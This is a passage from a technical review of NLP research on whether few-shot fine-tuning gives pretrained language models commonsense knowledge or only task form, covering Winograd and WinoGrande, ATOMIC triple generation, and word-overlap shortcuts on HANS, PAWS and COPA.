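| Model | Winograd | Winograd without associative sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 23.91 | 21.92 | 12.50 |
| RoBERTa-large | 47.83 | 42.47 | 12.50 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 57.61 | 54.79 | 20.83 |

Elazar and colleagues trust the WinoGrande results more because that dataset has fewer shortcuts, and they conclude that all the models perform at chance. On that reading, pretraining gave the models no usable common sense, and what they can do after fine-tuning came from the labels.

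The 25% chance level for getting both sentences of a pair right is misleading because it assumes independent guesses. A model that finds "large" likelier than "small" in any sentence picks "large" both times and solves no pairs. The published percentages for ALBERT-xxlarge on WinoGrande fit 144 pairs, of which it got both sentences right in 30, one right in 109 and neither right in 5. It therefore chose the same word for both sentences in about three quarters of the pairs. When it did switch words, it switched correctly in 30 of 35 pairs, whereas a model with no relevant information would do so about half the time. By the same calculation, BERT-large switched correctly in 18 of 20 pairs and RoBERTa-large in 18 of 22. The models did have some information about these sentences, possibly just word associations, but their preference for one word usually outweighed it.

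The Winograd column is also hard to dismiss. ALBERT solved 54.79% of the pairs that remained after the associative sentences were removed, while the fine-tuned RoBERTa scored at most 34.41% on damaged versions of those sentences. Shortcuts of that kind can't easily explain the whole score. Memorisation might explain more of it, since *WinoWhat* found 58.2% of the Winograd problems in one public training corpus.

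Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) point out in *oLMpics* that a zero-shot failure is ambiguous, because the wording of the test may be unlike the text the model was trained on. They therefore fine-tuned models on small sets of examples and compared the learning curves with those for a control task with almost no language in it. In one test, the model had to decide whether a person of one age was younger or older than a person of another. RoBERTa-large scored 98% without fine-tuning, but only chance level on the control, which kept little besides the two numbers and used nonsense words as answers. A version of BERT rose from 70% without fine-tuning to 100% with enough examples, but it also improved on the control, so it was partly learning the comparison during fine-tuning. Elazar and colleagues' learning curves for WinoGrande have no such control.

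### Can a training set cover common sense?

The central argument of *Back to Square One* is that there are too many everyday facts for any training set to include, so labels should teach the format of the task and the knowledge should come from elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues discuss a Winograd problem in which a ball crashed through a table because "it" was made of steel, and the solver needs to know that steel is strong. A model could learn this from a WinoGrande training example that contrasts a steel property with a wooden one and asks which was harder. That example would not help with the Winograd problem's twin, which is about styrofoam.

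A simple model gives a sense of the numbers. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, compare tasks that need many separate facts to collecting a full set of coupons. If $n$ facts are equally common and each example teaches one at random, the expected number of examples needed to see them all is

$$n\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n}\right) \approx n \ln n$$

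By the exact sum, WinoGrande's 40,938 training examples would cover about 4,500 facts. Covering 1.33 million facts, the number of triples in the 2020 version of ATOMIC, would take nearly 20 million examples. Real facts are not equally common, and a model can do well without all of them, but the calculation shows why a few hundred labels can't supply much knowledge.

Elazar and colleagues measured how much labels help by training each model on WinoGrande subsets of different sizes and testing it on held-out pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs solved, averaged over three runs per size.

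| Training examples | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.67 | 16.61 | 17.23 |
| 100 | 11.71 | 10.22 | 19.89 |
| 500 | 12.42 | 14.17 | 32.35 |
| 2,000 | 22.32 | 16.35 | 53.27 |
| 4,000 | 21.73 | 18.94 | 55.72 |
| 10,000 | 31.85 | 52.27 | 59.98 |
| 16,000 | 39.31 | 53.14 | 64.21 |

They read the slow rise as evidence that the models began with no commonsense ability and acquired a little from each batch of labels. ALBERT doesn't fit this account well. It gained 36 points from its first 2,000 examples, with a sudden improvement at 500, and only 11 from the next 14,000. Five hundred examples can't contain the facts behind most of the test questions, so ALBERT must have learned something more general from them.

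Elazar and colleagues offer two possible explanations, both of which they leave to future work. The first is that common sense consists of knowledge, such as the hardness of steel, and reasoning, such as comparing two materials. ALBERT may have already had some of the knowledge and learned the reasoning from the labels. The second is that many WinoGrande sentences are unnatural (people rarely speak of buying a "steel property"), and fine-tuning may have accustomed the model to them.

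A third possibility is the new output layer that the models in the table had to train. When Elazar and colleagues used the word-predicting layer from pretraining instead, RoBERTa solved 35.56% of pairs after 1,000 examples, compared with 16.33% with the new layer. Much of RoBERTa's slow start therefore came from having to learn the form of the task. With 16,000 examples, however, RoBERTa solved 53.14% with the new layer and 41.67% with the pretraining layer. ALBERT gained little from keeping the pretraining layer, even with 500 examples.

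*Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?* (2021) provides better evidence for the split between knowledge and reasoning. It fine-tuned BERT at successive stages of pretraining on two kinds of true-or-false question. Explicit questions give the model a general statement and the link to a particular case, for example that mammals have hearts and that a whale is a mammal, and the model judges whether a whale has a heart. Implicit questions omit the link, so the model has to supply it. Accuracy on explicit questions peaked after 15% of pretraining, whereas accuracy on implicit questions kept rising throughout and ended at 89%. Since the fine-tuning stayed the same, the later improvement must have come from pretraining, so the labels could teach the model how to draw the inference but not the facts it needed.

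The effect of unnatural wording is harder to assess. *WinoWhat* rewrote WinoGrande's development sentences so that the blank comes last, which should suit left-to-right models better. It also removed 82 faulty questions, some ungrammatical. Yet every model's score fell, with Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights dropping from 78% to 70%. Because the scoring method changed along with the wording, the drop doesn't show that awkward sentences are harmless. *WinoWhat* scored the original sentences by the probability of the words after the blank, and the rewritten ones by the probability of the option itself, which favours short and common names.

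### Three examples per relation

The best evidence that labels teach mainly form comes from a different task. In *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) trained versions of COMET to complete triples from ATOMIC's 2020 edition, which has 23 relations. Given an event such as "PersonX falls ill" and a relation, the model writes a likely effect, motive or reaction. In the smallest setting, they trained it on three triples per relation, or 69 in total, and used another three per relation to choose the training settings. None of the events and objects in the test questions appeared in the training set.

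Three annotators judged whether each generated triple was plausible, and their majority judgement was used. The table also gives METEOR, an automatic score for how closely the wording of the output matches the answers in the graph.

| Model and training | Accepted by people (%) | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no examples | 36.6 | 8.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on 3 per relation | 40.1 | 11.1 |
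| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on the full training set | 72.5 | 29.2 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 39.9 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3, 3 examples in the input | 71.7 | 17.8 |
| T5, 11 billion weights, fine-tuned on 3 per relation | 75.7 | 14.4 |
| T5, 11 billion weights, fine-tuned on the full training set | 86.4 | 34.1 |

With 69 examples, T5 produced plausible triples nearly 90% as often as with the full training set. Da and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the model an "interface" to knowledge it already has from pretraining. The GPT-3 result supports this even more directly. GPT-3's acceptance rate rose by 32 points, even though its weights never changed and three examples of a relation contain almost no information about the new events in the test.

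By contrast, GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights, gained 3.5 points from three examples per relation and another 32.4 from the full training set. This model either lacked the knowledge or needed far more examples to express it.

Da and colleagues also varied how the input expressed each relation. They normally used ordinary language, for instance "You are likely to find a nail in a". With 30 examples per relation, METEOR fell from 18.7 to 13.5 when they replaced the phrase with a new symbol whose meaning the model had to learn, and to 11.3 when they swapped the phrases among the relations. With 300 examples, the model trained on symbols scored only 18.5, about the same as ordinary wording achieved with 30. The wording would have mattered less if fine-tuning had been supplying the knowledge itself.

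Their last piece of evidence is where the weights changed. For each weight matrix, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, they measured the average absolute difference between its values before and after fine-tuning:

$$d = \frac{1}{mn}\left\lVert \Theta^{\text{after}} - \Theta^{\text{before}} \right\rVert_1$$

They also measured how far each row had rotated and whether the changes were concentrated in a few weights. In T5-large, most of the change was in the decoder, the half of the network that produces the output, and especially in its attention layers, which control how information moves between words. The feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, changed relatively little.

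This fits the interface account but doesn't establish it. Da and colleagues note that a low average can hide a large change in a few important weights. They also had no comparison model known to be learning new facts, so it's unclear whether such learning would have shown up in the feed-forward layers. The acceptance rates are stronger evidence, but a vague answer can be plausible for many events without showing much knowledge of any.

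### Do models mostly reuse answers from training?

Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*, reached a less favourable result with the same kind of task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on ConceptNet, ATOMIC and TupleKB, a graph of elementary science facts. The model could learn all three at once almost as well as it learned each one separately. Its METEOR score on ConceptNet rose from 5.1 to 17.8 after fine-tuning on that graph alone, and to 17.5 after fine-tuning on all three.

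But training on two of the graphs didn't help with the third, even when the model was then trained on only 1% of the third graph's triples, about 800 for ConceptNet. It should have helped if the model had learned a general interface to commonsense knowledge. The model may still have learned an interface specific to each graph's relations and phrasing, so the result rules out only the broader version of Da and colleagues' claim. The graphs also share few facts, which limits how much knowledge could transfer.

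Wang and colleagues then divided the test triples by whether the object, the part the model must generate, had appeared in training. The model did much better on objects it had seen. Removing triples with those objects from the training set lowered scores on those objects but hardly changed scores on unseen ones. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to link new subjects to familiar answers. Those answers may count as knowledge, but they may also be phrases that are common in the graph, which raise METEOR scores and are part of the task's form.

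### Limiting how much the model can learn

*Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models* (Ma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) addressed this question by varying how much of the model could change during training. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Prefix-tuning keeps those weights fixed and trains a small set of extra values that feed into each layer, about 1.4 million for BART compared with its 400 million weights. Autoprompt trains no weights and searches for ten extra tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to the input. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 156 bits, so Autoprompt can teach a model what to do but can hardly store facts.

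BART and GPT-2 large were tested on ProtoQA, whose questions resemble those in the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Name something a monk probably would not own". Answers score higher the more people gave them. With ten answers allowed per question, the models scored 30.7% and 37.5% respectively without training. Fine-tuning on all 44,964 training examples raised this to 63.0% and 62.6%, prefix-tuning to 60.8% and 62.9%, and Autoprompt to 42.4% and 44.6%. Autoprompt achieved about a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. This probably underestimates how much learning the form of the task contributes, because Autoprompt's search for good prompt tokens is unreliable.

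Ma and colleagues next trained the models on 18,855 examples whose answers shared no words with the answers to the test questions. Fine-tuning did much worse than with the full data, prefix-tuning lost less, and Autoprompt hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the 17,461 examples most similar to the test questions worked as well as using all of them, so the drop wasn't caused by having fewer examples. This supports the view that fine-tuned models take content from the labels. But training on answers that never contain the right words may also teach a model to avoid those words, which would exaggerate the effect.

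The same comparison showed a smaller effect on CommonGen, where the model receives three to five concepts and writes a sentence that uses them all. Cutting the overlap between training and test concepts lowered fine-tuned BART's score on CIDEr, another measure of similarity to reference answers, from 17.4 to 15.9, while a random set of the same size gave 17.1. The input already supplies the main words, so remembering answers helps the model less. Autoprompt produced no meaningful sentences on this task.

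Finally, Ma and colleagues rewrote 30 ProtoQA questions so that they needed similar reasoning but had different answers, and judged BART's answers by hand. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 54.8% on the originals to 42.3% on the new questions, and 44.7% of its answers were repeats. It put hockey first both for a sport that needs a lot of equipment and for one that doesn't. But it changed all ten answers when the question about the monk became one about things a monk would own.

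Ma and colleagues take the repeats as evidence that the model retrieves training answers without reasoning. The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence, because they had chosen original questions that the models answered at least partly correctly, so accuracy was likely to fall somewhat on any replacements. Autoprompt's accuracy also fell, from 43.7% to 30.9%, although it can't have memorised many training answers. Part of the drop must therefore come from the pretrained model or the difficulty of the new questions.

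### Task, model or scoring?

All three contribute to the disagreement, but model size probably matters most. The results suggesting that models learn common sense from labels come from models with fewer than 2 billion weights, while those suggesting that they learn only the form of the task come from T5 with 11 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion. Da and colleagues tested both sizes of model on one task with one set of judges, and the small model needed the full training set to match GPT-3's performance with three examples. The models also differed in their pretraining data and methods.

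In the same experiment, people accepted the output of GPT-3 with three examples and of the fully trained GPT-2 XL about equally often (71.7% and 72.5%), but their METEOR scores were 17.8 and 29.2. Labels seem to teach a great deal when judged by METEOR, because a model given few examples hasn't learned how the graph phrases its answers. Wang and colleagues relied on automatic scores of this kind. Scoring also distorts results on Winograd pairs, where a model with a strong preference for one word scores near chance and so appears to have no commonsense knowledge.

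The tasks also differ in that a model can complete a triple with any plausible fact it knows, but to solve a Winograd pair it must know one particular fact and apply it in two opposite cases. The same model, with the same knowledge from pretraining, could therefore do well on triples and badly on Winograd pairs.

Research on other tasks has begun to measure the distinction directly. Donoway and colleagues define excess description length as the information about a task that a model absorbs from its labels:

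$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

The first term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to label $y_i$ just before training on it, and the second is the fully trained model's average of the same quantity on new examples. If a model only has to discover the format, the difference shrinks to zero after a few examples and the sum stays small, but if it has to learn many new facts, the difference persists and the sum grows. *Bits That Count* applied this measure to tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, and found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and that a single example is sometimes enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen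 weights, far too few to store much knowledge, closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

Models learn some facts only partly in pretraining. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained language models on the identifiers of medical terms and found that they learned fastest where they already had a weak association that didn't reliably produce the right answer. If the same is true of everyday facts, a label can strengthen knowledge that was too weak to use after pretraining. That would still help only with the facts the examples cover, so the large gains some models make from a few hundred labels must come mostly from learning the form of the task, a way of reasoning or a shortcut.

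## Why do pretrained models learn shortcuts when labelled examples are few?

A small training set may contain no example that contradicts a shortcut. The labels then fit both the shortcut and the real task, so a model trained on them can learn either. Researchers have studied this most closely in inference tasks, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, and paraphrase tasks, which ask whether two sentences mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues base their claim about overfitting on this evidence, not on evidence from commonsense tasks, although commonsense datasets such as COPA also have shortcuts.

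### The word-overlap shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it or does neither. The most widely used training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 such pairs, with hypotheses written by crowd workers. Du, He and colleagues (2022) explain in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* that workers seem to produce many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. A hypothesis that reuses the premise's words is therefore usually entailed, and a model can score well by checking for shared words.

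The rule fails when word order matters. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, though it has the same words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used templates to generate 30,000 pairs for a challenge set called HANS. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, but only half are entailed. A model that relies on overlap answers "entailment" every time and scores 50%.

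BERT-base came close to doing this after fine-tuning on MNLI. It got nearly all the entailed pairs right but scored far below chance on the non-entailed pairs, including 0% on those that swap the subject and the object. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same pretrained model is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. BERT seems to have had the grammatical information it needed but not to have used it.

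### Having a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this distinction with training sets that fit two rules equally well. In one of their 20 tasks, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither feature. Each test sentence had only one of the two features, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. The researchers pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the released RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

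Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one that fit the labels, but they were strongly biased towards the surface rule when both fit. Only the released model used the grammatical rule with some regularity in that case. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer counterexamples to switch to the grammatical rule.

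The number needed also depends on how hard the right feature is to detect. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured this difficulty as a description length, the number of bits it takes to communicate a feature's values to someone who has the model's representations. An easy feature has a short description. For a shortcut $s$ and the real target feature $t$, they define

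$$\text{relative extractability of } t = \frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)}$$

A low value means that the shortcut is much easier to detect than the target. In one experiment, Lovering and colleagues trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the real rule was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect, 200 counterexamples were enough to eliminate the errors. But when the real rule was that the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the training data. They found the same relationship when they fine-tuned BERT, T5 and other pretrained models on generated English sentences. Word overlap is presumably easier to detect than who did what to whom, so a model should need more than a few counterexamples to stop relying on it.

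### What 727 counterexamples can do

MNLI does contain some counterexamples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. They fine-tuned several models on all of MNLI and tested them on HANS, averaging the results over five seeds.

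| Model | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

The pretrained models might have done better on HANS because pretraining taught them to handle such sentences regardless of the labels. To test this, Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. They conclude that pretraining helps a model generalise from a small number of counterexamples, but doesn't let it extrapolate to patterns absent from its training data.

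However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. The experiment shows that non-entailed pairs with high overlap matter as a group, but not that the 727 account for most of the effect.

Models also learn counterexamples to a shortcut more slowly than other examples. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS accuracy rose until around the tenth. Its training loss on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% word overlap took more than 15 passes to approach zero. This explains why Tu and colleagues, who trained for 20 passes, got 62.5% on HANS from a model that had scored 53.8% in earlier work. Someone who stops training when accuracy on ordinary examples levels off will stop before the model has learned much from the counterexamples.

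Tu and colleagues ran their most direct test on paraphrases. QQP is a set of 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. Two questions that contain exactly the same words are nearly always paraphrases in QQP, but usually not in the challenge set PAWS. BERT-base scored 36.1% on PAWS after training on QQP alone, and 45.9% after training on QQP together with MNLI and two other inference datasets. The researchers then repeated the joint training without certain examples.

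| Examples removed from joint training | PAWS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9 |
| 228 random QQP pairs | 44.3 |
| 228 QQP counterexamples | 38.2 |
| 727 random MNLI pairs | 45.0 |
| 727 MNLI counterexamples | 44.3 |

Removing the counterexamples from QQP, the target dataset, eliminated most of the gain, while removing those from MNLI made little more difference than removing random pairs. The extra tasks seem to have helped BERT learn from the few counterexamples already in QQP. The drop to 38.2% may overstate how much of the gain was lost, because BERT trained on QQP alone might also do worse without those 228 pairs. Even the best score in the table is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

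### Accuracy that falls as labels are added

A few-shot training set may contain no counterexamples to a shortcut. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa-large with no labelled examples and with 16 to 512 per label. They used prompt-based fine-tuning, in which the model filled a blank between two sentences with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". For each training-set size, they trained on five random samples and took the median score.

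The table gives their results for three training sets, each followed by its challenge set. SNLI is an older inference dataset. The Scramble Test contains pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and the same sentence with the two people swapped. The QQP and PAWS figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, so they aren't comparable with the PAWS accuracies above. The last column shows results for a modified training method.

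| Test set | No labels | 512 per label | 512 per label, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| QQP (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| PAWS (F1) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |

Scores on the ordinary tests rose by 33 to 47 points, while scores on all three challenge sets fell. Measuring only MNLI accuracy, which rose steadily, would have missed this decline. The change was clearest in the part of HANS that rearranges the premise's words, where accuracy reached 100% on entailed pairs and dropped below 10% on non-entailed pairs, the pattern the overlap rule produces.

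The model started with only a modest ability to ignore overlap, which HANS tests, and lost most of it. Utama and colleagues stress that its zero-shot score was higher on HANS than on MNLI, but guessing gives 50% on HANS and only 33% on MNLI, so the model was further above chance on MNLI.

The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the loss, because HANS accuracy also fell with three other templates, from 61.3–62.0% to 52.7–56.0%. Smaller models lost their ability entirely, with RoBERTa-base, for instance, falling from 58.1% to 49.9%. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with a new output layer gave 52.6% on HANS with 512 examples per label, slightly worse than the prompt-based method.

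### Keeping the weights close to pretraining

Utama and colleagues interpret the fall as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys an ability that a network acquired earlier. Their remedy is to penalise the model for moving its weights away from their pretrained values. The training loss becomes

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{FT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

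Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary loss on the labelled examples, $\theta_i$ is a weight's current value and $\theta_i^*$ is its value after pretraining. The constant $\lambda$, set to 5,000, controls the strength of the penalty. The mixing factor $\alpha$ rises from near 0 towards 1 during training, passing one half after 60% of the steps, so the penalty dominates at first and $L_{\text{FT}}$ at the end.

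With 512 examples per label, the penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS, but only about a third of the losses on PAWS and the Scramble Test. It lowered scores on the ordinary tests by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Freezing part of the network was less reliable. With the first 18 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers frozen, HANS accuracy was 61.6%, but MNLI accuracy fell to 76.5% and the Scramble Test score to 45.3%, below the score without any remedy.

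These results show that limiting the change in the weights helps, but they don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning erases the model's earlier knowledge or only leaves it unused. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) supports the second possibility. It examined models trained on artificial tasks and found that their original abilities persisted after fine-tuning, underneath a small learned change called a "wrapper". If the same is true of RoBERTa, it learned from the few-shot labels to answer from word overlap without losing its knowledge of grammar.

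A better score on a challenge set can also be misleading, because the model may still rely on shortcuts. *Think Twice* (2023) measured how much question-answering models relied on particular shortcuts and found that even models trained directly on datasets normally reserved for testing robustness relied on them more than people did. Part of the gain on HANS could likewise come from something other than reduced reliance on overlap.

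### How many counterexamples does a small training set contain?

RoBERTa-large became worse at HANS with 512 labelled examples per label, yet it scored 77.1% after training on all of MNLI. The number of counterexamples may explain the difference. If a fraction $p$ of the full dataset consists of counterexamples, a random sample of $n$ examples has

$$\text{expected number} = np, \qquad P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

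For MNLI, $p$ is 727 divided by 393,000, or about 0.19%. McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 counterexamples, so the table gives results for both counts. Each size counts examples from all three labels.

| Examples per label | Total examples | Expected counterexamples (count of 727) | Chance of none | Expected counterexamples (count of 261) | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 0.09 | 92% | 0.03 | 97% |
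| 64 | 192 | 0.36 | 70% | 0.13 | 88% |
| 512 | 1,536 | 2.8 | 6% | 1.0 | 36% |
| All | 393,000 | 727 | 0% | 261 | 0% |

A training set with 16 examples per label will probably contain no counterexamples, and one with 512 per label will contain about three. Even those may not help, because 133 of the 261 counterexamples that McCoy and colleagues found have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

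Robustness may therefore fall and then recover as labels are added. The first few hundred examples make overlap look reliable, and only a much larger set contains enough counterexamples to correct this. This also explains why studies disagree about longer training. Tu and colleagues found that it helped, but when Utama and colleagues varied the number of passes over the data, accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs dropped at once and then stayed low. More passes can help a model learn from a training set with 727 counterexamples, but not from one with none.

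The evidence for the recovery is reasonable. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned with a new output layer, scored 52.6% on HANS after 1,536 examples in one study and 77.1% after 393,000 in the other. But the fall was observed with prompt-based fine-tuning, and the two studies also differ in training length and other settings. Neither study tested one model with one method from zero labels to the full dataset, so the point at which the score starts to recover is unknown.

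It is also uncertain whether the number of counterexamples matters more than their proportion. Adding random examples raises the number but leaves the proportion at 0.19%, whereas Warstadt and colleagues and Lovering and colleagues changed the proportion in training sets of roughly fixed size. Counting only pairs with complete overlap is also crude. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI pairs that fully support the shortcut, so a sample of 48 would contain only about 0.3 of them on average. A model that learns the shortcut from so few examples must learn it mostly from pairs with partial overlap. Partial counterexamples may therefore matter too, and a set with 512 examples per label would include nearly 100 of the roughly 25,000 pairs whose removal brought most models near chance.

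### Larger models can improve without counterexamples

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, found a different pattern in larger models. They used prompt-based fine-tuning on OPT, Meta's family of left-to-right models, in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion weights. The training sets had 2 to 128 examples from MNLI or RTE, a smaller inference dataset, and they drew ten different samples of each size. They tested the models on the part of HANS that rearranges words.

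In the smallest models, more examples improved accuracy on ordinary test questions but left HANS accuracy low, as in RoBERTa-large. In the larger models, HANS accuracy rose with the number of examples. With only 16 examples from MNLI, most runs of the three largest models did at least as well on HANS as on ordinary test questions. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the contrary result of Utama and colleagues to the small size of RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million weights.

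Counterexamples can hardly explain this improvement. The researchers dropped MNLI's neutral pairs, but even if all 727 counterexamples were among the remaining pairs, a sample of 128 would contain fewer than 0.4 on average. A larger model may instead start with a stronger preference for the right feature, so that a few ordinary labelled examples are enough to make it rely on that feature. If so, the fall and recovery may occur only in small models.

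The success depended partly on how the researchers chose which saved version of each model to test. The strongest results come from versions selected by their accuracy on HANS itself, which would require labelled counterexamples in practice. When the researchers instead selected by ordinary accuracy after training on 16 examples, only the largest models did well on HANS. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model with 13 billion weights on 128 examples and found that fifty random HANS examples were enough to tell good versions from bad ones, but those fifty also need labels, in addition to the training set. Results also varied widely between samples of the same size.

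GPT-3 shows a similar pattern without fine-tuning. Du and colleagues describe a comparison in which it scored slightly below fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and QQP, but above them in most tests on HANS and PAWS. It still did much better on the HANS pairs that agree with the overlap rule than on those that contradict it. GPT-3 is hundreds of times larger than the other two models, so its advantage may come from its size rather than from in-context learning. When Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on models of equal size, fine-tuning generalised about as well and often better.

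### Which words do few-shot models rely on?

Challenge sets test for shortcuts that researchers already suspect. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, looked for unsuspected ones by measuring how much each word contributed to a model's answer. They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with a new output layer, on up to 1% of several datasets. To find the words associated with each label, they took the most important words in each of 1,000 test examples and scored them by local mutual information:

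$$\text{LMI}(e, y) = p(e, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid e)}{p(y)}$$

A word $e$ scores highly for label $y$ if it is often important and occurs with that label more often than expected by chance.

Before fine-tuning, BERT labelled almost every IMDB film review as positive, and its accuracy was 49.7%. Training on nine reviews raised this to 60.3%, but the model's new negative answers relied on common words unrelated to a film's quality. Words such as "bad" and "good" appeared among the most important only when it was trained on 0.5% of the data, or about 100 reviews, and accuracy was then 84.7%. Much of the first improvement therefore came from correcting the model's preference for one answer, not from learning to recognise an unfavourable review. This isn't surprising in a model that was still wrong on 40% of reviews, but it shows that few-shot training can improve accuracy without teaching a model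 much about the task.

Chen and colleagues also report that the words BERT relied on for "entailment" came to resemble those typical of entailed pairs in the training data, while the match for the other two labels didn't improve. They take this to confirm that models learn the overlap shortcut. The evidence is indirect, because their measure counts single words and doesn't record whether a word appears in both sentences.

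### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that the overlap shortcut persists in both models and datasets, but it hasn't repeated the few-shot experiments on current models. *UNMASK* (2026) again fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI. The model scored 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on non-entailed pairs that rearrange the premise's words. Automatically searching for shortcuts and training the model to avoid them raised these scores to 63.8% and 54.3%, but lowered the MNLI score by 0.9 points. The second gain is imprecise because the 54.3% score had a standard deviation of 19 points over three seeds.

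New datasets still contain the shortcut. *SEA-NLI* (2026) presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and tests a rule that uses only the proportion of shared words. The rule reached an F1 score of 57.0% on the unfiltered data, 54.1% on the standard version and 39.7% on a version filtered to be hard.

Larger models can benefit from word overlap without any fine-tuning. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), models including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights tended to do worse on inference about metaphors when the two sentences shared fewer words. Those pairs also tended to be longer, so overlap may not be the only cause. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared models given further training on data that was 10% or 90% spurious. The higher level often, but not always, lowered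 performance.

*JustLogic* (2025) tests deductive reasoning, but a simple rule based on shared words and negation answers 71.8% of its questions correctly. When the researchers rescored the models on questions where word overlap can't help, weaker models lost a lot of accuracy and the strongest lost very little. The lead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over Meta's Llama 3 70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points.

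## Which shortcuts do commonsense datasets contain, and do few-shot models use them?

Commonsense datasets usually require a model to choose the most plausible of several options, so a shortcut is usually a property of the options, such as a word that occurs mostly in right answers. Researchers look for shortcuts by training a model on the options without the question, by shuffling the words so that little grammar remains, or by counting how often each word appears in right and wrong options. These methods have found shortcuts in several commonsense datasets, but it is much harder to show that a model trained on a few examples uses them.

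### Counting words in COPA

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, counted the words in the options of 500 COPA questions. They used three measures that Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had devised for a dataset of arguments. For a word $k$ and $n$ questions with two options each, the measures are

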